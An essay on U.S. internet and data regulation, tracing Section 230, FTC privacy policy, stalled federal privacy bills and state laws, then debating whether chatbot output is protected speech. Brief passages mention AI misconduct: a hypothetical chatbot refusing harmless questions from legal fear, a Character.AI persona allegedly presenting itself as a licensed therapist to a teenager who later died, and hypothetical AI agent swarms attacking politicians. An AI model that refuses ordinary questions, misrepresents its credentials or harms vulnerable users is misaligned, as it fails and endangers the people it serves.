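Section 230 protects online services both when they leave material up and when they take it down. A court may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

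Suppose a user of a review site falsely writes that a restaurant poisoned its guests. The restaurant can sue the user but not the site. If the site deletes the review, the user generally cannot sue the site for deleting it. But if the site's own staff wrote the review, the restaurant can sue the site, because the protection does not cover a service responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information.

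The official text, the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and communications privacy. Congress added another for sex trafficking in 2018. The section overrides any inconsistent state law, so in 1996 Congress limited what states could do as well.

The best evidence for this view is the law's statement that U.S. policy is to preserve a competitive free market for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". But this is one of five policies the law lists, and two of the others concern filtering tools for parents and the vigorous enforcement of criminal laws on obscenity, stalking and harassment. The final law also left out a House provision that would have denied the FCC any new power to regulate the internet's content or economics. Congress clearly favored markets in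 1996, but it did not rule out regulating the internet later.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a court made the first protection much stronger. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack. The user told buyers to call "Ken" at a number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had no connection to the advertisement. Zeran received death threats, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued the company for reacting too slowly.

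Section 230 forbade courts to treat AOL as a publisher, like a newspaper. Zeran argued that AOL was still liable as a distributor, like a newsstand. The statute did not mention distributors, which are liable for a libel they know about, and Zeran had told AOL about this one.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected this argument. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects both. He also warned that if every complaint could create liability, a service with millions of posts would have an incentive to delete whatever anyone complained about. Other appeals courts followed this reading, so a website usually has no legal duty to remove a libel even after the victim reports it.

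Several critics think the courts went beyond what Congress wrote. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned *Zeran* in 2020, and the law professor Adam Candeub called for a return to the original meaning in *Returning the Communications Decency Act to Its Text and Purpose* (2022). If the critics are right, judges made part of the choice that this view attributes to Congress. But Congress has amended Section 230 twice since *Zeran* was decided in 1997 without overturning it, and in 2002 a House committee wrote that the courts had interpreted the law correctly.

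### The Clinton administration's Framework

On July 1, 1997, five days after the Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban, the White House (1997) published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Eighteen federal agencies had prepared it under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton. Magaziner called it a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). The Framework has five principles:

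1. The private sector should lead. The government had helped pay for the early internet, but private companies had driven its growth. Governments should therefore encourage self-regulation and, where the industry needed common standards, let private bodies organize them.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions. Buyers and sellers should be free to make their own agreements online. The administration argued that technology was changing so fast that many rules would be out of date before they took effect.
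3. Where government must act, it should aim for a legal environment that is "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". Its proper tasks included preventing fraud, ensuring competition, and protecting intellectual property and privacy.
4. Governments should recognize that the internet is unusual. They should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit it, and they should revise or repeal old laws that got in its way.
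5. The same legal principles should apply across state and national borders. The administration therefore wanted the internet to be free of tariffs and opposed new taxes on online commerce.

Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow these principles in any future action on electronic commerce, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). The directive did not bind Congress. In November 1998, the United States and Australia issued a joint statement advising governments that had to regulate to rely on a "light touch" (White House, 1998).

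The administration made exceptions to its light-touch approach. It pressed for stronger copyright treaties, and it promoted encryption systems with a way to recover lost keys, partly because criminals could use strong encryption to hide messages from the police. These exceptions fit the view that Washington chose to leave the internet to the market, since they show the administration deciding case by case where it wanted rules.

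The White House preferred self-regulation for personal data but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if companies failed to protect privacy effectively. It was less willing to wait on children's data, and Congress passed a law to protect that data in 1998. The White House also expected filters to make broadcasting-style rules for online content unnecessary.

The Framework's privacy chapter also mentions the First Amendment, as a protection for the free flow of information, which the administration wanted to balance against privacy. The content chapter is harder to reconcile with the view that Washington chose to leave the internet to the market. While the agencies were preparing a paper in favor of filters and self-regulation, the Justice Department was defending the indecency ban before the Supreme Court. The administration might well have kept that ban if the Court had allowed it.

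### The Trade Commission asks for a privacy law

The promise to reconsider the policy on privacy came due within three years. The FTC had been checking whether websites followed four practices:

- notice, meaning that a site tells people what it collects and why
- choice about any further use of the data
- access, so that people can see and correct their own records
- reasonable security

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission found that only 14% of sites disclosed anything about their data practices. It asked Congress for a law on children's data but gave the industry more time to regulate itself on everything else. In 1999 a majority of the commissioners again advised against a general law.

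In early 2000 the FTC surveyed 335 randomly chosen commercial sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. Of the random group, 97% collected personal information and 88% now disclosed something about it. But only 20% of those collecting it even partly followed all four practices, and only 8% displayed a seal from a self-regulatory program. The FTC had no general power to require any of the practices on sites not aimed at children. In *Privacy Online* (2000), a 3–2 majority of the commission concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress to make all four practices mandatory for consumer websites.

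Thomas Leary, one of the two commissioners outside the majority, also wanted a law. He told the Senate in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that "some legislation is appropriate". He thought clear notice would usually be enough, and that the law should cover offline businesses too. Most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in at least a notice requirement, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*.

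The fifth commissioner, Orson Swindle, opposed the whole plan. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he argued that self-regulation was working, since the share of sites that disclosed something had risen from 14% to 88% in two years. He objected to judging sites by all four practices at once, because 55% of the random group gave adequate notice and the same share mentioned security. He called the failure to weigh costs against benefits the report's "most fundamental flaw" and feared that small companies would leave the market.

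Swindle also raised the First Amendment. He treated the sale of personal data as equivalent to commercial speech, and complained that the majority had not checked whether its proposal would survive in court. So at least one senior official made the constitutional argument eleven years before *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court's ruling on prescription data. But the argument took up only about one page of his 27-page dissent, and most of the rest concerned evidence, costs and competition.

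The agency changed course after the 2000 presidential election. Timothy Muris, President Bush's choice for chairman, set out a new privacy program in October 2001 in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*. "It is too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation," he said, as quoted in eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001).

Muris pointed to the privacy notices that banks had just sent out under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," he said, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001). He added that internet growth was slowing and that consumers would pay for a new law. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) reports another objection, that data collected offline could do as much harm as data collected online. These are practical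 objections that a court ruling would not have answered.

Muris did want to enforce the existing laws more strictly. CBS News (2001) reported that he planned to spend 50% more on privacy and to create a national list of people who did not want calls from telemarketers. The agency opened that list in 2003, and a federal appeals court upheld it the next year against a First Amendment challenge. The list is good evidence for the choice view because it shows the agency could restrict a large industry's use of personal data, and win in court, when its leaders thought the benefits justified doing so.

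### Where the preference for markets came from

Bush's election explains the timing of the reversal, but not why officials of both parties had started out so confident in markets. James Whitman, a law professor at Yale, offered a cultural explanation of the American approach to privacy in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004). Europeans, he argued, think of privacy as a matter of dignity, meaning control over how they appear to others. In 1867 a Paris court let the novelist Alexandre Dumas stop the sale of photographs that showed him with an actress, though he had agreed to pose for them. Whitman traced this idea to laws that once protected only the honor of aristocrats and later protected everyone's. Americans, in his view, think of privacy as liberty, above all the freedom to keep the government out of their homes, so they worry about the police where Europeans worry about newspapers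 and companies.

Whitman's account fits the constitutional law well, since the Fourth Amendment restrains the police but not data brokers. It explains the missing statute less convincingly. The four practices the FTC wanted to require go back to an American government report from 1973. In a survey cited by the FTC in 2000, 82% of people in online households agreed that the government should regulate how online companies use personal information. Swindle objected that only 47% agreed strongly, and that the survey offered two ways to agree and only one to disagree. Even so, it is hard to blame the missing statute on a lack of public demand.

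In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, compares three models of technology regulation. The American model is driven by markets and prioritizes innovation, the Chinese model is driven by the state and serves political control, and the European model is driven by rights. "Market-driven" fairly describes Section 230 and the Framework, but it does not explain why the government adopted them.

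Mei and Sag deny that European rules are really about rights. They attribute Europe's caution about data to its experience of Nazi and communist informers, whereas Whitman thought its ideas about privacy were much older. They attribute the American approach to a long distrust of central power and to law and economics, a school of thought that judges legal rules by their costs and benefits. Its best-known advocate, the judge Richard Posner, argued that privacy is valuable mainly for what it helps people achieve, and that the law should not protect it where secrecy makes markets less efficient. A government that thinks this way will tend to wait for evidence of harm before it acts.

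Some of Mei and Sag's evidence is weak. They cite *Mathews v. Eldridge* as a sign of Posner's influence, but that case was about disability benefits, and the Supreme Court decided it in 1976, two years before Posner's main article on privacy. The FTC's records support them better. Swindle's main complaint was that nobody had counted the costs, and Muris was a law-and-economics scholar. In a later FTC speech, Muris said that it matters whether someone misuses information, not whether they collected it online.

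Mei and Sag attribute the lack of an American law on false information online to the First Amendment rather than to these economic reasons, and write that it "is no accident". They see the United States as having the rights-based system on this issue, while Europe manages risk. So even these critics of the usual story explain the gap in data law by policy and the gap in content law largely by the Constitution.

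### How free the choice was

Section 230 protects online services more than the First Amendment requires. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that the seller knew what was in it. The ruling did not bar liability for a seller who did know. A law making websites liable for libels they knew about and failed to remove would therefore probably have been constitutional, at least if it kept the usual safeguards for speech about public figures.

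Congress wrote a law of this kind for copyright in 1998. A website that hosts pirated songs is safe from damages only if, among other conditions, it removes them promptly after a proper complaint. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2000 for illegal content in general. Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to deal with sex trafficking, and in 2023 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the change violated the First Amendment. Congress could therefore have made websites liable for much more than they are.

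Still, lawmakers in 1995 were thinking about the Constitution. Two months before the House voted for the Cox–Wyden plan, Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich called the Senate's indecency ban a clear violation of free speech. Protecting companies that filtered voluntarily let Congress act against pornography with little risk that a court would strike down the law.

Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê take this argument further in *Free Speech* (2015), which Google helped fund. They argue that "the First Amendment constituted cyberlaw", meaning that it shaped the statutes as well as the court rulings. The First Amendment kept services from having to censor their users and helped defeat stricter privacy rules. This allowed companies to build a business on publishing almost anything and selling targeted advertising. Chander and Lê describe free speech as an industrial policy.

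If they are right, the constitutional and policy explanations overlap. A member of Congress who voted for Section 230 out of respect for free speech was making a policy choice for a constitutional reason. The distinction still matters in practice because Congress can repeal Section 230 by an ordinary vote but cannot overturn *Reno* that way.

The choice view has a different weakness on personal data, because Congress voted to protect websites from lawsuits but never voted against a general privacy law. The Framework was a presidential policy that promised a later review, and Muris spoke only for an agency whose approval Congress did not need. In May 2002, seven months after his speech, the Senate Commerce Committee approved an online privacy bill anyway, but the full Senate never voted on it.

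## The view that lobbying and deadlock mattered more than principle

The third explanation is that companies lobbied against strict rules in a Congress where a few leaders can stop a bill that most members support. By this account, most attempts to regulate personal data in Washington have stalled as the 2002 privacy bill did, and "limited government" describes the result but doesn't explain it. Supporters of this view argue that Americans cannot object in principle to regulating communications, because the federal government has done it since the 1790s.

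### Two centuries of communications policy

In 1792 Congress set newspaper postage at a cent for up to 100 miles and a cent and a half beyond that, while a letter could cost 25 cents. Letter writers in effect subsidized newspaper delivery. Starr, in *The Creation of the Media* (2004), argues that political choices like this one shaped modern communications as much as inventions did. At one point the United States had four times as many post offices per person as England or France, according to a review of the book in Christianity Today.

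Starr acknowledges that the government left the telegraph and the telephone to private companies, which became monopolies, while most European governments ran these networks themselves. But Congress made telephone companies common carriers in 1910, so they had to serve anyone who asked, at reasonable rates and without unjust discrimination. In 1968 the FCC stopped AT&T from forbidding customers to attach their own equipment, which later made it easier to sell modems. The lightly regulated internet of the 1990s therefore reached most homes over a heavily regulated telephone network.

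Public money paid for much of the early internet too. The Defense Department funded its predecessor, the ARPANET, from the 1960s, and the National Science Foundation ran the main American backbone until 1995. For most of that time the foundation barred ordinary commercial traffic.

Radio had the strictest rules. Before 1927 the private sector allocated frequencies itself, and stations drowned each other out. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, asked the industry to regulate itself, but his appeal "went largely unheeded", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Congress then created an agency to license stations in the public interest. The FCC took over this work in 1934 and developed the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views fairly, at their own expense if no sponsor would pay.

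*Red Lion* began with a 15-minute broadcast on a Pennsylvania station in November 1964. Billy James Hargis, a preacher, said that the journalist Fred Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges and had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time whether or not he paid.

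The Supreme Court upheld the order, along with general FCC rules on personal attacks and political editorials. Frequencies were scarce, so the government had to choose who could broadcast, and a licensed company had no constitutional right to keep everyone else off the air. The Court considered the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount". In 1974, however, it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

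The end of the fairness doctrine does not fit the lobbying account well. In 1987 Congress voted to write the doctrine into statute, President Reagan vetoed the bill as contrary to the First Amendment, and the FCC dropped the policy two months later. A constitutional principle seems to have mattered a great deal, although it was the president's reading of the Constitution rather than the Supreme Court's, and no court ended the doctrine.

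### Strong government, open to private interests

In a 2008 essay on the myth of the "weak" American state, the historian William Novak attacked the idea that American government was traditionally small. He called the idea "ubiquitous but wrong-headed" in an interview with the French magazine La Vie des idées. Novak looks less at the size of the government in Washington than at what sociologists call infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into everyday life. By this measure, the country's nearly 90,000 units of government, along with courts and the private companies that build public works, make a strong state. *Government by Improvisation* (Bates, 2021) reports that historians of the nineteenth century have largely accepted this view, though some still have doubts.

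Surveillance is even stronger evidence against the view that Americans keep their government small. Gerstle (2010) points out in *A State Both Strong and Weak* that the government watched hundreds of thousands of people during the Cold War and the War on Terror. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Intelligence agencies also buy personal data from commercial brokers, according to a report they declassified in 2023. This gives the government a reason not to regulate data brokers, but it does not show that the government blocked a privacy law.

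Gerstle, replying to Novak, thinks the same features make the American state weak as well as strong. Even in the 1930s and 1940s, when federal power grew quickly, individual states frustrated many of Washington's plans. Southern states, for instance, used their control over federal welfare money to exclude Black people. When the government works through private companies, they can use public power for their own ends. American politicians run for office often, and the Constitution does not provide public money for campaigns, so parties have long depended on private donors.

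Novak's history refutes only the simplest version of the limited-government explanation. It cannot explain why Congress regulated radio in 1927 but not personal data in 2000. One possible reason, from Gerstle, is that power in the United States is so divided that organized interests have many chances to stop or weaken a law. The failed privacy bills are a good test of this explanation.

### What Congress removed in 1974

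The Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies' records, began as a broader bill. Senator Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat, wanted to regulate both government and private companies' databases, with a federal board to oversee them. Business groups opposed the wider coverage, and President Ford opposed the board. The Senate committee took private companies out of the bill, and the House version had never included them. Congress instead created a commission to study the question. In 1977 the commission recommended separate rules for particular industries, which is roughly what Congress later passed.

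### The bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

Members of Congress from both parties now say they want a national privacy law. They disagree mainly about whether it should override state laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue.

The **American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022)** came closest to passing. It would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide a product or for listed purposes such as security. It would also have banned discrimination in the use of personal data, overridden many state laws and allowed some private lawsuits. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) describes this as a "grand bargain" in which Republicans got preemption of state laws and Democrats got strong protections. Kerry, of the Brookings Institution, had proposed such a bargain in 2020.

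The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, 2022, with two California Democrats voting against it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, then declined to bring it to the floor because the state's leaders did not want Congress to override their privacy law. Kerry reports that influential California representatives had been willing to defy Pelosi in a floor vote. But the bill might have failed in the Senate anyway, because Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee there, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

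Cantwell wrote the next version, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. A subcommittee approved it in May. Some Republicans objected to the civil rights section, so McMorris Rodgers removed it. Its removal led Democrats and many advocacy groups to withdraw their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed private lawsuits, and Republican House leaders reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to proceed. The full committee scheduled a vote for June 27 but never held it.

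House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act (2026) without Democrats. It lets a company collect any data relevant to the purposes the company itself discloses, and gives people a right to opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. It bars private lawsuits by leaving enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, and it overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions.

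At the SECURE Data Act's first hearing, in June, all the subcommittee's Democrats opposed the bill, according to IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. They would accept federal minimum standards that states could exceed, but this bill would bar states from going further. Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called weak rules with broad preemption "worse than no federal data privacy law at all". By September, a privacy expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) called the chance of any comprehensive privacy law that year "vanishingly small".

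The dispute over lawsuits is largely about money. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case in 2021. Republicans think lawyers abuse these rights to sue. A House committee aide quoted by S&P Global complained that lawsuits had extended the 1988 video privacy law far beyond its purpose. Fitzgerald answered that without private suits the new bill would be "essentially unenforceable", because regulators will not take on individual cases. As a compromise, the two earlier bills allowed lawsuits but restricted them in order to protect small businesses and discourage excessive litigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*.

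Children's privacy is more popular but has fared only a little better. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill on children's online safety and privacy, but House leaders, some of whom worried about free speech, let it die. In June 2026 the House passed its own version. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators had already rejected it as too easy on technology companies.

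### What the lobbyists wanted

Federal disclosures show that Amazon spent about $21 million on lobbying in 2022, the year of the first bill, and Meta about $19 million. Meta's spending rose to about $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including taxes and antitrust, so they do not measure how much the companies spent on privacy lobbying or what it achieved.

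A 2017 vote shows industry influence more clearly. The FCC had adopted a rule requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling their browsing histories. The providers objected that Google and Facebook faced no such rule. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, by 50–48 in the Senate and 215–205 in the House, with no Democrats voting for repeal. The providers had a fair point about unequal treatment, but Congress could also have addressed it by extending the rule to websites.

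On a general privacy law, though, the technology industry has wanted Congress to act. Companies generally favor a mild federal law that overrides state laws and bars private lawsuits. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, wants "a consistent national framework" to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws. Congress has not passed such a law. The decisive obstacle in 2022 was a Democratic speaker protecting a state law stricter than the industry wanted, and in 2024 it was Republican leaders. In 2026 Democrats opposed a bill that much of the industry liked.

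Deadlock therefore explains the missing federal statute better than lobbying does. Lobbying helps explain the deadlock, since companies have strong preferences about the two issues that divide the parties, but the public record shows what legislators objected to much more clearly than who persuaded them. The GDPR also suggests that lobbying alone is not enough to block a law. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to it, many at companies' request, and it still passed.

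### What the states managed to pass

CCIA counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws as of November 2026. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, counts 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law mostly applies to very large companies. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed their laws in 2026, to take effect in 2027 or 2028.

California acted first, in 2018, after a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law to the voters. Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to fight the measure. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law first. The legislature did so within days and without a dissenting vote, partly because a law passed by voters would have been much harder to amend. The companies' lobbyists had the same arguments and access as before, but they lost because Mactaggart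 could bypass the legislature. There is no federal ballot initiative, so nobody can bypass Congress in the same way.

Most of the other laws resemble one another. According to Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, they typically have these features:

- Companies must tell people what data they collect, but remain largely free to decide what to collect.
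- People can see, correct, delete and move their data, and can opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising.
- Many laws require consent for sensitive data, such as health information.
- The state attorney general enforces the law, usually with fines of $5,000 to $10,000 per violation. Many laws give companies 30 to 60 days to fix a problem first.
- Individuals cannot sue. California allows it, but only over data breaches.

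This template comes from a bill that failed in Washington State. Virginia adopted it in 2021. Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill and had defeated or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Amazon called the premise of the story flawed. Kentucky later used the template too, and its law inspired the SECURE Data Act. StateScoop reported that the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, who had worked on the state's law, testified for the federal bill. So Fitzgerald had some grounds for telling Congress that the similar laws are "a statement on Big Tech’s influence".

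Not all of these state privacy laws are industry laws, however. Maryland strictly limits what companies may collect. Delaware has extended its law to companies that handle the data of 10,000 people, down from 35,000, according to Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) finds that Republican states are now loosening the template while Democratic states tighten it.

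These laws are good evidence against the strong form of the claim that the Constitution forbids general privacy legislation. California's has been in force since 2020, even though technology companies readily sue states. But most of the laws rely on notice and a right to opt out, which are relatively easy to defend in court, and companies have little reason to challenge a statute they helped to write. The laws' survival is therefore weaker evidence that courts would uphold a law that forbids collecting data in the first place, and Maryland's law is a better test of that.

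The state laws also weaken the idea that conservatives reject privacy regulation on principle. Alabama's legislature passed its privacy law by votes of 104–0 and 34–0 (DLA Piper, 2026). The law still reflects a preference for markets in what it leaves companies free to do.

### Belief and constitutional design

Defenders of the other explanations have two good replies. The first is that lobbyists succeed partly because people believe them. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee, as saying at the June hearing, "We're competing with China to innovate." Guthrie may well have thought so before meeting any lobbyist. The worry that small businesses cannot follow dozens of different state laws is also reasonable, whoever pays to publicize it. A company that funds politicians who already agree with it may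 have helped them win office, but it has not changed their opinions.

The other reply is that deadlock is part of the design. A federal law must pass the House and the Senate and normally needs the president's signature, and the framers of the Constitution wanted this to be difficult. *Federalist* No. 62, usually attributed to James Madison, defended the Senate as a check on the "facility and excess of law-making", while admitting that the same check might sometimes block a good law. On this view, limited government is working as intended when a privacy bill fails because too many people can block it.

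This is only partly right. The House speaker's power to keep a bill off the floor and the Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending debate come from the chambers' rules and customs, not the Constitution. Pelosi stopped the 2022 bill, and Republican leaders helped stop the 2024 bill, before either reached the obstacles Madison had in mind.

Veto points also protect whatever law already exists, including strict regulation. In 1974 the law hardly limited what private companies did with data, so inaction by Congress suited them. By 2026 about half the states had privacy laws, which inaction leaves in place. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency that year but still could not pass a bill to replace those laws.

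## Whether AI output counts as speech

The rulings on online speech and data described so far concerned material that people created. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces sentences that no person wrote, using a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects such sentences. The answer will largely determine how hard it is to defend a binding AI rule in court.

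Suppose a state forbids chatbots from telling people which medicines they can safely combine. If the answers are speech, the law is content-based and must survive strict scrutiny. If they are not speech, a court would normally apply rational-basis review, which almost any health law passes because it need only be reasonably related to a legitimate goal.

Free-speech groups fear what governments would do if AI output did not count as speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns of "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a similar warning that a government could allow only output that recognizes two genders. These fears seem exaggerated. Paper and ink are not speech, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on them because it singled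 out the press. A law against chatbots that criticize the governor would probably fail too, since its purpose would be to suppress an opinion. Whether AI output counts as speech matters more for laws like the one on medicines, which restrict lawful information for nonpolitical reasons.

### The rights of readers, developers and users

The usual case for protecting AI output relies on the rights of the people who make and use a chatbot, so the chatbot needs no rights of its own. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the AI researcher Peter Henderson considered the rights of the company that created the program, the people who read its output and the people who use it to write something of their own. They thought the users' rights, both to read and to speak, probably mattered more than the company's.

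The argument about readers starts from cases in which the speaker's rights hardly mattered. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read it, without considering what rights a publisher in Beijing had. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concludes that people may read a text and judge it for themselves wherever it comes from.

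Barthold also considers the objection that readers have a right only to the information that remains after the state has regulated its source. He answers with the 1959 bookseller case. The Court worried that a seller who faced punishment for any obscene book on the shelves would stock fewer books of every kind, and that the public would lose access to them. An AI company that fears penalties for certain answers might likewise make its chatbot refuse to answer many harmless questions.

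Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that courts have never required a human author. The Supreme Court protected violent video games in 2011 even though the player's choices helped determine what appeared on the screen. Courts have also protected recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices, so speech need not be profound to be protected. Lyons thinks a patient asking a chatbot about a diagnosis, or a tenant asking about the law, is looking for the kind of information the First Amendment protects.

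The developer's claim comes from *Moody*, in which the Court treated a company that ranks posts for a feed as an editor. Barthold says that an AI company makes editorial choices too. It selects the text the model learns from, rewards some kinds of answers in later training, and sets limits, called guardrails, on what the model will produce. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, and Barthold takes this as proof that they saw the pictures as Google's expression. But the episode also supports the other side, because Google had set a general preference for diversity and the model turned it into particular images that Google did not want.

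The user's claim is the easiest to accept. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper, then corrects and signs it, is speaking with the help of a tool, much like someone who uses a word processor.

### Whether anyone is speaking

The main objection to treating AI output as speech is that nobody chose the particular words. Justice Barrett raised a version of this objection in her concurring opinion in *Moody*. If a platform's algorithm removes posts that support a certain candidate, she reasoned, people at the company have decided which message to exclude, and the software carries out their decision. An algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like might be different. She also asked about owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it to remove "hateful" content. If a language model decides what is hateful, has "a human being with First Amendment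 rights" made an expressive choice?

Barrett did not answer the question. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether an AI system's decisions are as expressive as human ones when even its programmers do not really understand them. Kagan's majority opinion said in a footnote that it did not cover feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, a newsletter post from July 2024, counted eight of the nine justices as skeptical. Reaching eight requires reading the footnote as a sign of doubt, but it only left a question open. Four justices raised doubts themselves, and they were discussing software that sorts other people's posts, not software that writes.

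Law professor Peter Salib applied the objection to chatbots in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that developers build models that can produce almost any text, so a particular answer does not convey the developer's message. It isn't the user's message either, because the user who asked the question did not know the answer. Salib accepts that people use AI to speak and to learn, and that the First Amendment therefore places some limits on regulating it, but he thinks courts should apply less demanding tests than strict scrutiny.

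An essay published in 2026 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes a way to draw the line, borrowed from copyright law. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture whose only author, he said, was his "Creativity Machine". The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that an author must be human. For works made with AI, the office asks how much a person contributed creatively and how far that person could predict the result. The essay would ask the same before treating someone as the speaker of AI output:

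- A journalist who writes an article and uses AI to tighten the prose is the speaker.
- An artist who tries hundreds of prompts and combines the best results gets protection for selecting and arranging them.
- A campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to attack certain politicians, and has no part in writing the thousands of messages they post, is not the speaker.
- A site that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day with little human review is presumed not to be the speaker, unless it can show real editorial choices.

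This test works well for the swarm but less well for an ordinary user. Copyright rewards people for creating something new, but the First Amendment also protects people who repeat what others wrote. A senator who reads an aide's speech aloud is speaking, and so is a marcher carrying a printed sign. Someone who reads an AI-written essay, agrees with it and publishes it seems to be in the same position, even if they could not have predicted any of its sentences.

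Barthold thinks any test of human choice is unworkable. The painter Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and a librarian has not read every book in the library. In 1995 the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade even though they let in nearly every group that applied. Barthold requires only that a person made some choice along the way and that the result is expressive. But people make choices in designing all software, so under this test, whether a program's output is protected depends almost entirely on what counts as expressive.

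The editorial argument is more convincing for guardrails than for individual answers. A company that trains its model to refuse racist jokes has decided what it will not publish, and *Moody* would be an obstacle to a state that ordered it to stop refusing them. But nobody at the company decided what the model would tell a particular patient about a particular drug.

For that kind of answer, the reader's right is the better argument. The Knight Institute's essay counters that the earlier cases all involved a human speaker. It cites a court that refused to recognize a right to hear captive monkeys, even though the monkeys communicated with sounds and gestures. It also notes that in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court required people who claim a right to listen to show a connection to specific speakers. The second point is probably weaker, because if the state made a chatbot refuse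 a patient's question, the patient could easily say what information the state had kept from them. The monkeys are also a poor comparison, because a chatbot answers in plain English and the patient can act on what it says.

The two sides ultimately disagree about why the First Amendment protects information. A chatbot's answer about a drug may be unprotected if the reason is that one person is communicating with another, but it is probably protected if the reason is that people should be free to find things out. Judges could avoid choosing between these reasons as long as every text had a human author.

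### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also used one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. According to the complaint, within months he was addicted to the app, had become withdrawn and had quit his school basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

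His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Her claims included negligence, defective design, deceptive practices and wrongful death.

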